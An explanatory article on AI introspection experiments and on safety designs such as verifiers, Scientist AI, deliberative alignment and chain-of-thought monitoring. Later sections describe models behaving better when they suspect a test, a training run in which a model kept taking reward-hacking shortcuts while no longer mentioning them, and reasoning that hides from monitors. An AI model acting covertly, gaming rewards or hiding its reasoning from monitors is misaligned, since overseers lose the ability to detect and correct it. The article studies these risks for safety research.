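*Post-training* is the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought equally often whether or not one was present, so its 40% rate isn't evidence of detection. The last row shows the result of removing the direction in the activations that drives refusals. Training an assistant to refuse, or to deny having thoughts, seems to suppress some accurate reports as well as false ones.

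Opus 4.1 failed most of its trials. In one odd failure, after an injection of the concept "ocean", it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Its performance also depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injected concept.

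Another of Lindsey's experiments tests whether a model uses its earlier internal state to judge whether it intended a word. The researcher puts an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asks whether it meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally reports that the word was an accident. If the researcher also injects "bread" into the activations from before the word, the model tends to report that the word was intended. The text is the same both times, so the answer must depend partly on the earlier activations.

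### Predicting its own answers

A model might also know things about its own behaviour that an outsider couldn't learn from examples. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues tested this by training models to answer questions about what they would do. One question gives the start of a sentence, "Near the summits of Mount", and asks for the second character of the model's continuation. If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

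For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They then tested both on new sets of tasks:

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Prediction by itself | Prediction by the other |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

The advantage held in both directions, so it can't be due to one model being more capable. More data didn't remove it, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving at about 35%. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model, without including any questions about GPT-4o itself. GPT-4o's predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

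*Self-simulation* could explain these results. The model would compute "Fuji" internally, as it does when completing the sentence, and then take the second letter. This would also explain why the models couldn't predict the main character or length of a story they would write, since a story is too long to work out in one pass. A robot that answered "which way would you go?" by running its planner would be equally reliable, even with no record of how the planner works. For short answers, a researcher can also run the model and see what it outputs.

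*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) offers a similarly simple explanation for such knowledge. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to start its answers to 500 questions with words chosen at random from a list of 50. The model could then predict its first or second word, although it had not been trained on questions about itself. Training had linked each question to particular words, and asking about the question seems to have been enough for the model to recall them.

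Other researchers found no such advantage in models without special training. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, studied 21 open models with pairs of sentences that differ in grammar, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". They measured each model's preference in two ways:

direct preference = ln P(sentence 1) − ln P(sentence 2)

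stated preference = ln P(answer "1") − ln P(answer "2"), when asked which sentence is better

If a model can consult its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a near-identical model, such as one trained the same way from different random starting weights. In tests, the match depended on how similar the two models were, with no added advantage when a model was compared with itself.

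The comparison with near-twins may be too severe a test, because if two models assign almost the same probabilities, a model that read its own perfectly would predict its twin's almost as well. The low agreement between the two measures within each model is more informative. It was only about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although both measures usually favored the grammatical sentence. The models seem to have answered from general knowledge of grammar.

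These results conflict less than they seem to. Before training, Binder and colleagues' models also did little better than always guessing the most common answer. Both studies therefore suggest that models of that period couldn't do this by default, and Binder and colleagues show that training could help with short answers.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter definition, under which a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same computation or less. Someone who reads a thermometer and concludes that they have a fever hasn't introspected, because anyone else could have read it.

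In one experiment, researchers asked four models to judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each word. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, regardless of the actual setting. Each model was also no better at judging its own temperature than other models were at judging it. But temperature acts after the network has calculated its probabilities, so the activations have no direct record of it. The experiment shows how easily a guess from text can pass for introspection, but it provides little evidence about whether models can report states that are in the activations.

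### When the input gives the answer away

*Can LLMs Introspect? A Reality Check* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. A model's report must depend on its internal states beyond what the input reveals, and it must come from a representation *about* those states. The paper argues that well-known experiments fail to meet one or the other.

In a 2025 experiment, Ji-An and colleagues computed a number from a model's activations for each of many sentences and used it to sort the sentences into two groups. After seeing labelled examples, the model could predict the group of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the word vectors that enter the network, before any layer has processed them. The classifier did at least as well as the model. They also repeated the test with an arbitrary direction in the activations that had no connection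 to the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy fell to about what it would get by always naming the more common group.

In a second experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used prompts that contradicted facts a model had learned, for instance by stating that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict which of three levels described how strongly its activations encoded each answer. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. A classifier given only the two answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", scored 49% and 57%. For Gemma 3 27B, the model scored 48% and 42%, and the classifier 55% and 48%. The comparison is uneven, because the classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from 30, but it still shows that a model could succeed at this task without detecting how strongly its activations encode each answer.

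Concept injection doesn't have this problem, since the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues' objection is that "someone changed my activations" and "something is odd" are true on exactly the same trials. They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which nobody touches the activations but the prompt insists that the model is obsessed with a concept and must keep bringing it up. The table shows how often models said that a thought had been injected when the only other option was that nothing had been done:

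| Model | Nothing done | Injection | Gaslight prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and some detections, and they too labelled gaslight prompts as injections. The researchers then added "prompt manipulation" as an option. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B attributed 40% of real injections to injection and 38% to the prompt. It attributed 17% of gaslight prompts to injection and 28% to the prompt. The model may have been slightly able to tell injections from gaslight prompts, but its results varied widely between concepts and were near chance with the other wording.

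This is good evidence that the reports don't specifically track injections, but weaker evidence that they don't track internal states, because a prompt that instructs the model to have an obsession also changes its activations. A model could correctly detect that a concept is unusually active but misidentify the cause, and Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might not identify where a state came from. They also couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

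Their second condition is harder to test. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew unusually large. Like a smoke alarm, it would often be right, but its accuracy alone wouldn't show that it represented anything about itself. Singh and colleagues say that behaviour can't show whether a model meets this condition without evidence about the mechanism.

### The mechanism inside the network

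Macar and colleagues traced the mechanism in Gemma in March 2026. They looked for *features*, recurring patterns that a separately trained tool extracts from the network's calculations, and found two kinds:

- *Evidence carriers*, in the layers just after the injection, become more active as the injection gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and different concepts activate different ones.
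- *Gates*, in later layers, are most active when nobody has injected anything. They promote the answer "No".

An injection activates evidence carriers, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "Yes". When the researchers reset the 200 strongest gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. If they made the model begin its answer with "Yes", it could still often name the concept (46.2%, down from 57.7%). Detecting an injection and naming the concept therefore rely largely on different parts of the network.

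One objection is that injections merely make a model more inclined to say yes. One experimenter found that steering a Mistral model shifted it towards "Yes" almost as much on questions like whether 1 + 1 = 3 as on questions about the injection. Two other results help answer the objection. Lindsey found no such rise in Opus 4.1 on unrelated questions. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between them in each direction. In 23.3% of pairs, the model detected both injections. If detection depended only on a single "yes" direction, it could have detected at most one of the two.

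The team also found that in OLMo, a model whose developers published each stage of training, the ability first appeared with training on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Imitating good answers alone didn't produce it, and neither did training on pairs with shuffled labels.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues used a task that leaves less room for interpretation. Each prompt contained ten labelled words, and the researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first thing it would write, so it couldn't infer the answer from text it had already written, and nobody had to judge a free-form reply.

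| Model | Injected word identified | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 12% |

Random guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. The results are averages over six kinds of label. They overstate how often an arbitrary injection would be detected, because the concepts tested had done well in earlier trials. Llama was especially erratic, with false alarms on 87% of trials without an injection when the labels were shuffled digits.

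Zou and colleagues studied *attention heads*, the parts of the network that carry information from one position in the text to another. They found 32 *gate heads* in the middle layers of each model, 3–4% of all its heads, that influence whether the model reports a position at all. One or two *router heads* in a later layer help select which position it reports. To separate the two roles, the researchers took a run with no injection and replaced the outputs of both groups. The gate heads' new outputs came from a run with an injection at one word, and the router heads' from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3–5%. When the researchers reset the gate heads to normal, the models mostly answered "none" more often, even when the router heads still carried a location.

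The gate heads also help explain why some concepts are easier to detect. The easier concepts changed the heads' inputs only slightly more than the harder ones, but the heads were better aligned to pick up those changes. Injecting a random pattern of the same size left the models below chance, so they weren't simply responding to a large disturbance.

Neither study fully answers the objection about oddness. Gates that respond to many kinds of disturbance are roughly what we would expect in an anomaly detector. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change counts as introspective access if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change into words. This is partly a dispute about definitions. They found that putting the concept's word in the list without an injection rarely produced a correct report. But one word in a list disturbs the model much less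 than a prompt that demands an obsession, and they didn't test the gaslight prompt. The studies show that the reports come from an identifiable internal process that researchers can switch off, but not whether that process represents the model's state or only reacts to a disturbance, like the smoke alarm.

Singh and colleagues would count it as one kind of evidence if other parts of the system used the signal, for example to hedge or change course.

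### Knowing and acting

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) presents the benchmark that Upreti and colleagues cite as a case of monitoring without control. The benchmark tests 16 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. It first measures each model's strengths with 5,000 questions in eight subject areas. To avoid relying on stated confidence alone, it also has the model bet points on its answers, skip questions, choose between an easy and a hard question, or pass a question to a tool or a person.

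The main experiment has 597 tasks, each with two parts that need different skills. A subject counts as weak for a model if its accuracy there was below its own median. The score is the *confident failure rate*:

confident failure rate = (weak-subject parts that the model did alone and got wrong) / (all weak-subject parts)

Wang tested models under four conditions: without help, with their own scores from the first stage, with those scores and an instruction to use them, and under an outside program that enforced limits based on the scores. The failure rate was 60.0% without help and 14.3% with the outside program. Showing the models their scores made no significant difference.

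The 76% reduction is less informative than it seems because skipping a part or handing it off doesn't count as a failure. A program that skipped or handed off every weak-subject part would bring the failure rate to zero, however few tasks were finished. A comparison table in the paper also gives the reduction as 62%. The result for the second condition is more interesting, and it doesn't depend on the outside program. The models were given the relevant numbers and still attempted work they were likely to get wrong.

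Their self-knowledge was also limited. On tasks that combined two subjects, every model's average confidence was above 73%, while its accuracy was below 54%. What they did know may not have come from introspection, since a model could have learned from its training data that language models are bad at a certain kind of arithmetic. MIRROR therefore tests whether models use information about themselves, wherever it came from.

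### Training a model to report on itself

Training can make models much better at detecting injections. Macar and colleagues trained a single pattern that they added to Gemma's activations on every run. On 100 concepts not used in training, detection rose by 75 percentage points with no false alarms. Such a small change is unlikely to have built a new mechanism, and their analysis suggests it mainly made the model more willing to report injections. They also describe work by Rivera and Africa, who retrained a Qwen model more extensively. The retrained model detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts and named 71.2%, again without false alarms, but it became worse at refusing harmful requests.

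A report explaining an ordinary decision would be more useful than one about an artificial injection. Singh and colleagues call an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result so far. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between options such as apartments or holidays on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person gave random weights to five attributes, and the model could learn these weights only from 5,000 example choices. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how much each attribute counted. Its answers had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. Models without this training couldn't guess the weights (correlation 0.10).

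After further training on accurate reports for some of the people, the correlation rose to 0.74 for the rest. It also rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for choices where the model's weights came from its ordinary training and had not been set deliberately. The training generalised unusually broadly, but the model may still have been recalling stored facts about its preferences rather than monitoring its decisions as it made them.

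Other training has generalised less well. Binder and colleagues' models could predict the properties they had trained on across new sets of tasks, but they did not consistently improve on tests of self-knowledge that were less like their training. In one test that matters for honesty, Llama was trained to predict whether it would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time, so Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

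*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) shows that a language model can have an internal state without reporting it. The experiment injected a pattern associated with pain into a model to test whether the model would report it, not whether it felt pain. The pattern changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could still read it from the activations at the point where the model formed its answer. But no way of asking produced more reports than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. After training, the model named the state without error. The lack of a report is therefore poor evidence that a state is absent, and an accurate report after training may show only that researchers have connected the state to a word.

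Testers need to change the question as well as the concept to find out whether training has produced anything more general. For example, in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) train small models to say which of ten sentences an injection affected, then test them on questions about injection strength, which were left out of training.

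## Building and training systems so that reflection governs action

In MIRROR, showing models their own test scores changed little, but an outside program prevented most of their failures because the models couldn't act without it.

Designers can make reflection govern action by building the system so that no action runs unless a prediction or judgement supports it. They can also train a model to reason about an action before taking it and to follow the conclusion it reaches.

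### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three parts:

- The **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what its designers are unsure about.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** checks the system against the specification, using the world model, and produces a proof or an upper limit on the chance of a violation.

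The AI system's output takes effect only if the verifier approves it. The AI can be an ordinary neural network that nobody understands, because the guarantee comes from the verifier's check. Winfield's consequence engine also checked actions in advance, but it simulated only one predicted future for each action, while a verifier can cover every future the world model allows.

Suppose the delivery robot needs to cross a footpath, which will take two seconds, and a pedestrian is 8 metres from the crossing point. The specification requires the robot to stay at least 1 metre from people and ranks this rule above arriving on time.

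1. The planner proposes crossing now.
2. The world model doesn't guess what the pedestrian will do. It allows any movement at up to 3 metres per second.
3. The verifier works out the worst case. The pedestrian can cover at most 6 metres in two seconds, which leaves a gap of 2 metres. Every allowed movement therefore satisfies the rule, and the robot crosses.
4. If the pedestrian had been 6.5 metres away, the worst case would have left only half a metre. The verifier would have refused, and a simpler backup controller would have made the robot wait.

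Most pedestrians walk at about half that speed, so the robot will often wait unnecessarily. But its designers don't need an accurate model of human behaviour, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt anyone could build one that people could also understand.

The proof applies only to the world that the model describes. If a cyclist comes down the footpath at 8 metres per second, faster than the model assumes, the proof no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend a monitor that checks the model's assumptions while the system runs and hands control to the backup if any of them fails. The backup has to bring the system to a safe state, because a self-driving car, for example, can't simply switch off at speed.

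They also show how doubt about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system is safe in the model for n steps, then

chance of staying safe in the real world ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, the guarantee is about 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. Using a short proof horizon and checking again before the system continues makes each proof easier and limits how long the system relies on it, but the risk still accumulates over a whole day of driving.

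Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that an understandable, separate world model may be easier to build than an understandable policy for the same domain. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a different judge, a *Scientist AI* that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. Its world model generates theories T that could explain the data D, and weights each by how probable it is. A second part, the *inference machine*, uses the theories to answer questions. For the chance that an action a causes harm, the ideal answer is

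P(harm | a, D) = Σ_T P(T | D) · P(harm | a, T)

The system maintains several theories at once, so a single confident mistake has less influence. It also separates what people write from what is true. If a log entry reads "the footpath is clear", the system treats this as evidence that someone wrote those words, and must still estimate whether it is clear.

Suppose an AI agent manages a delivery fleet under the rule "do not endanger the public", and it proposes sending 40 robots past a school at three o'clock.

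1. **Interpret the rule.** The Scientist AI finds two plausible readings. On the narrow one, the robots must not hit anyone. On the broad one, they also must not crowd the footpath so badly that people step into the road.
2. **Estimate the risk.** The chance of a collision is 0.1%. Crowding depends on when the school day ends. One theory, with a probability of 25%, has the children leaving at three, which would make dangerous crowding 80% likely. On the other theory they have already left, and the chance is close to zero. The overall chance of crowding is therefore 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%.
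3. **Decide.** The operator has set a limit of 10%. The plan has at least a 20% chance of violating one of the readings, so the system blocks it.

If the system had weighted the narrow reading at 0.7 and the broad one at 0.3, the average risk would have been about 6%, and the plan would have passed. Bengio and colleagues instead have the system estimate the chance of violating *at least one* plausible reading. The disadvantage is that small risks add up. With ten independent readings and a 2% risk of violating each, the chance of violating at least one is 18%, so the system would block this plan too. Someone also has to decide which readings count as plausible.

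The fleet agent could estimate the same risk itself, but training may have rewarded it for deliveries and so encouraged it to underestimate dangers. A Scientist AI would gain nothing from either answer. Critics worry that a system trained only to predict could still develop goals. Even without goals, its predictions can change what happens, as when a forecast of a traffic jam sends drivers elsewhere.

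Bengio and colleagues list several precautions. Training uses a fixed set of data and gives no reward for results in the real world. The system keeps no memory between questions. Operators can ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, which removes the effect of the prediction itself. The system also gives shorter theories a higher starting probability, so ten extra bits describing a hidden goal would make a theory 1,024 (2¹⁰) times less probable at the outset.

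That last argument holds only if the hidden goal is an addition to an otherwise equally good theory and training finds something close to the ideal answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the problem needs more research. They also require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so operators would need a second very powerful system. People could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers.

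### What exists by late 2026

The parts of Guaranteed Safe AI exist for narrow problems. Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and have verified some controllers against them. More open-ended uses are much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser that rejects a sequence unless it can show that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Its world model would have to relate molecular structures to disease. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct".

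Recent progress has probably improved the verifier the most. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped in 2024 that AI would take over much of the expert work of writing proofs, and by late 2026 AI systems had produced computer-checked proofs of famous open problems. But proving a theorem faster doesn't show whether it describes the real footpath.

Scientist AI is less advanced, and was still under construction in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio launched LawZero, the organisation developing it, in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. He and his colleagues plan to first adapt an existing language model as a guardrail, and later train a full Scientist AI from scratch. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reports that LawZero has published a formal safety case for its guardrail, which is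 a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Such an argument can expose the assumptions behind a design, but it can't replace tests of a finished system.

### Who checks the model and the specification

Both designs shift the problem of trust to the world model and the specification. A proof of safety can't be relied on if the model leaves out cyclists, or if the specification covers only collisions when people also care about crowding. Someone has to check both, which is much harder in the wider world than on a footpath.

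Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world. Putting those assumptions in a separate world model lets regulators and outside experts challenge them. The model can also include its own uncertainty, as in the formula above. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be operating in a world predictable enough to model.

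The first reply is the strongest. A company that only tests its robot also assumes that the tests resemble real streets, perhaps without anyone having written that assumption down. The third reply is weaker, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, while a verifier needs a model that covers every plan the system might propose. The system's knowledge may also be in a form that no person can inspect.

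The formula for uncertainty also has a weakness, because someone must estimate ε. An estimate based on ordinary driving may be far too low for the situations that a planner seeks out, as with the rule missing from Aguilar Martín's board game. A Scientist AI has the same problem if all of its theories leave out the same fact.

Specifications have a similar problem. "Harm" has no precise definition, and a measurable substitute can stop tracking harm once a system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system where possible. For example, a safe distance between a car and a pedestrian is easier to define than correct recognition of pedestrians by the car's camera software. They also suggest using AI to find cases where two proposed specifications disagree, which people could then settle.

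These replies make the approach reasonable for systems with a narrow range of actions. A delivery robot can do harm in a limited number of ways, and its operators can define most of them. Nobody yet has a specification that would make the proof worth having for an assistant that gives advice on any subject.

### Deliberative alignment

Training can put some of this checking inside the model. In 2024 Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced *deliberative alignment*, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. Earlier methods mostly trained models on examples of good and bad answers, and left them to infer the rules. The method has four steps:

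1. Give a model the relevant rules along with a user's request, and have it write out its reasoning and an answer.
2. Have a second model, which also has the rules, score the results, and keep the best ones.
3. Remove the rules from the requests, and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and answers that remain. It now has to recall the rules from its weights.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning. The second model rewards answers that follow the rules, but it can't see the reasoning.

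Suppose a delivery company has trained an assistant this way, and one rule is "record a parcel as delivered only if there is a photo or a signature". A robot has left a parcel at an empty house, and the robot's camera has failed. In its reasoning, the assistant should recall the rule, note that it has neither a photo nor a signature, and conclude that it must record the delivery as unconfirmed and tell the customer.

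Guan and colleagues reported that their models resisted more attempts to trick them into breaking the rules and refused fewer harmless requests. These goals usually conflict, because refusing more often makes a model safer but less useful. The models also handled kinds of requests that this training didn't include. But the method doesn't replace everything the model learned earlier. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour to the *base model*, the text predictor that developers start from, and uses this to make reasoning models safer when they run.

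Better behaviour doesn't show that the reasoning caused it, because the model may have learned to recognise bad requests directly and to write a suitable rule beside its refusal. To check, testers could swap the reasoning, as in the hint experiments, or change a rule and watch the model's first decision afterwards, as in the revaluation test. Because step 3 puts the rules into the weights, editing the company's rulebook doesn't affect the model until someone retrains it or puts the new rule in its instructions. Dreamer's policy has the same limitation when an operator edits its world model.

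### Covert actions and awareness of tests

In 2025 researchers used deliberative alignment to reduce *covert actions*, in which a model hides or distorts information that matters to its task. The company's assistant would be acting covertly if it recorded the parcel as delivered and left out the camera failure. The training made such actions much rarer, but part of the improvement came from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

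A simple calculation shows how this can mislead. Suppose a model acts covertly in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. Before training it suspects a test in 10% of runs, so its overall rate is

0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%

Now suppose that training makes it suspect a test in 60% of runs and changes nothing else:

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%

In this illustrative example, covert actions have halved in the tests, but the model still acts covertly in 20% of the situations it takes to be real, the same rate as before training. A fair comparison uses runs from before and after training in which the model is equally suspicious that it is being tested. If the 20% rate had fallen too, the training would have changed more than the model's ability to recognise tests.

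This matters for reflection because a model that reasons more before it acts has more opportunity to work out that its situation is artificial. Its reasoning still governs its action, but the model acts on the thought "this may be a test" instead of on the rule. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for separating such influences by measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common.

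### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Training can also break the connection between what a model writes and what it does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem.

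Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often the model used words related to them. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) also quotes the report as finding that features of solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.

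If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start of training there were 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The 61% can't be the fall in the number of mentioned shortcuts, because the total would then have dropped by almost half. The model mostly used fewer words about shortcuts, and someone who counted those words would have concluded that training was working.

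The run was small and was not used in any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run, though it is only one comparison.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had already warned of this danger in 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They also showed that developers stand to lose an effective way to detect shortcuts. A weaker language model monitoring OpenAI's o3-mini detected them far better when it read o3-mini's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.

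### What to reward

The model doesn't need any intention to deceive for this to happen. Suppose that an honest attempt at a task succeeds 60% of the time and earns 1 point when it does, a shortcut always earns the point, and the penalty for a detected shortcut is 0.8. The table gives the average reward if the penalty depends on what the reasoning says, and if it depends on a separate check of the solution that catches 75% of shortcuts:

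| What the model does | Penalty based on the reasoning | Penalty based on the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Reinforcement learning makes whatever behavior earns the most reward more common. With the first penalty, that behavior is taking the shortcut without mentioning it. With the second, it is the honest attempt, and a model gains nothing by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning.

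The second penalty has another advantage when the check is poor. If the check catches only 25% of shortcuts, each shortcut earns 0.8 on average, and training will favour shortcuts over honest work. But shortcuts still earn the same whether or not they are mentioned in the reasoning, so people who read it may notice the problem and improve the check.

So developers should reward and penalise what the model does, and use a judge that can't see the reasoning. If the judge read the reasoning to decide whether the solution was a shortcut, the penalty would again depend on what the model wrote. Deliberative alignment hides the reasoning from its judge during reinforcement learning for this reason. Developers must then accept reasoning that sometimes discusses bad ideas, since training that text to look better would make it less informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and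 colleagues, 2025) recommends more broadly that developers consider how each of their decisions affects the readability of a model's reasoning, which it calls a fragile opportunity.

Some rewards for the reasoning may still be safe. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with *mutual information*, which for a request x, reasoning c and output y is the average of

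ln [ p(y | x, c) / p(y | x) ]

If an output has a probability of 0.9 after the reasoning and 0.3 without it, the value is ln(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the reasoning doesn't change the probability, the value is zero. No monitor decides which thoughts are acceptable, so training gives the model no incentive to leave a shortcut out of its reasoning.

Bakker and Anwar tested this method on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor, in one case because of training against a monitor, and it improved all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, it made unsafe responses easier to predict and the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. But reasoning that argues for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint could still be rewarded, because it could predict the output very well. The method is therefore better suited to making reasoning influence an answer than to making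 it report everything that shaped the answer.

Rewarding a model's forecasts is also safer than rewarding its confessions, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. *Internalizing the Future* uses this kind of check to reward accurate confidence.

### Latent reasoning

All of this assumes that there is text to read. *Latent reasoning* removes it by letting a model carry out intermediate steps in its activations. An ordinary language model finishes each pass by choosing a word, and the next pass starts from the text so far. In one form of latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal state back in directly:

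- written: activations → word → next pass
- latent: activations → next pass

A *looped transformer* gets a similar effect by running the same layers several times before it writes each word. A 60-layer model that runs its layers four times performs 240 layers of computation between one readable word and the next.

Developers have good reasons to want models that reason in activations instead of written words. One word from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits of information, while a list of 5,000 activations, stored at 16 bits each, has room for 80,000. The model can also keep several possibilities open where a written sentence would commit it to one. In 2024, researchers at Meta built a small model of this kind, *Coconut*. It did better than written reasoning on a logic task that required search, but worse on school mathematics.

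Frontier models may already use latent reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) argues that OpenAI would cross a safety "redline" by adopting a technique that makes models reveal less of their thinking. Stronger models also do more of their hard reasoning without writing it down, even when they aren't designed to. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) links this trend to better pretraining.

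A latent step can govern an action as fully as a written one. The Sokoban network revised its routes without producing any text, and its next moves followed from the revised routes. But designers can't check latent steps by looking for a hint in the text or swapping one written argument for another. They have to use probes and interventions, which require access to the weights and a good guess about what to look for.

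This makes structure more important. A verifier that checks the robot's proposed crossing doesn't need to know how the planner arrived at it, so it works equally well with written and latent reasoning. Latent reasoning weakens deliberative alignment more, because nobody could read the reasoning to check whether the model had considered the rule.

### Choosing a design

Developers can combine the choices below. For example, a company could train its fleet agent to reason about the rules without basing the reward on that reasoning, and also require a separate system to approve each plan.

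| Design choice | What it secures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A verifier must approve each action | No action runs unless it meets the specification in the world model | The model or specification leaves out something that matters |
| A predictor without goals estimates harm, and a limit decides | The agent doesn't judge its own plan, and doubtful readings of a rule count | All of its theories share an error, or it blocks too many harmless plans |
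| A monitor checks the model's assumptions, with a backup controller | The system can reach a safe state when the model stops fitting the world | The monitor misses the change, or the backup takes over too late |
| Training on written rules (deliberative alignment) | The model considers the rules before it acts, without a separate system | It follows them more closely when it suspects a test, and new rules may require retraining |
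| Rewards based on actions, with the reasoning hidden from the judge | The model gains nothing by leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning | The judge misses shortcuts, so they become more common |
| Penalties for what the reasoning says | Reasoning that looks better | The model stops mentioning shortcuts and keeps taking them |
| Rewards for reasoning that predicts the output | A closer connection between the reasoning and the answer | The reasoning can still leave out what biased it |
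| Latent reasoning | More computation and more information between written words | Nobody can check the steps by reading them |
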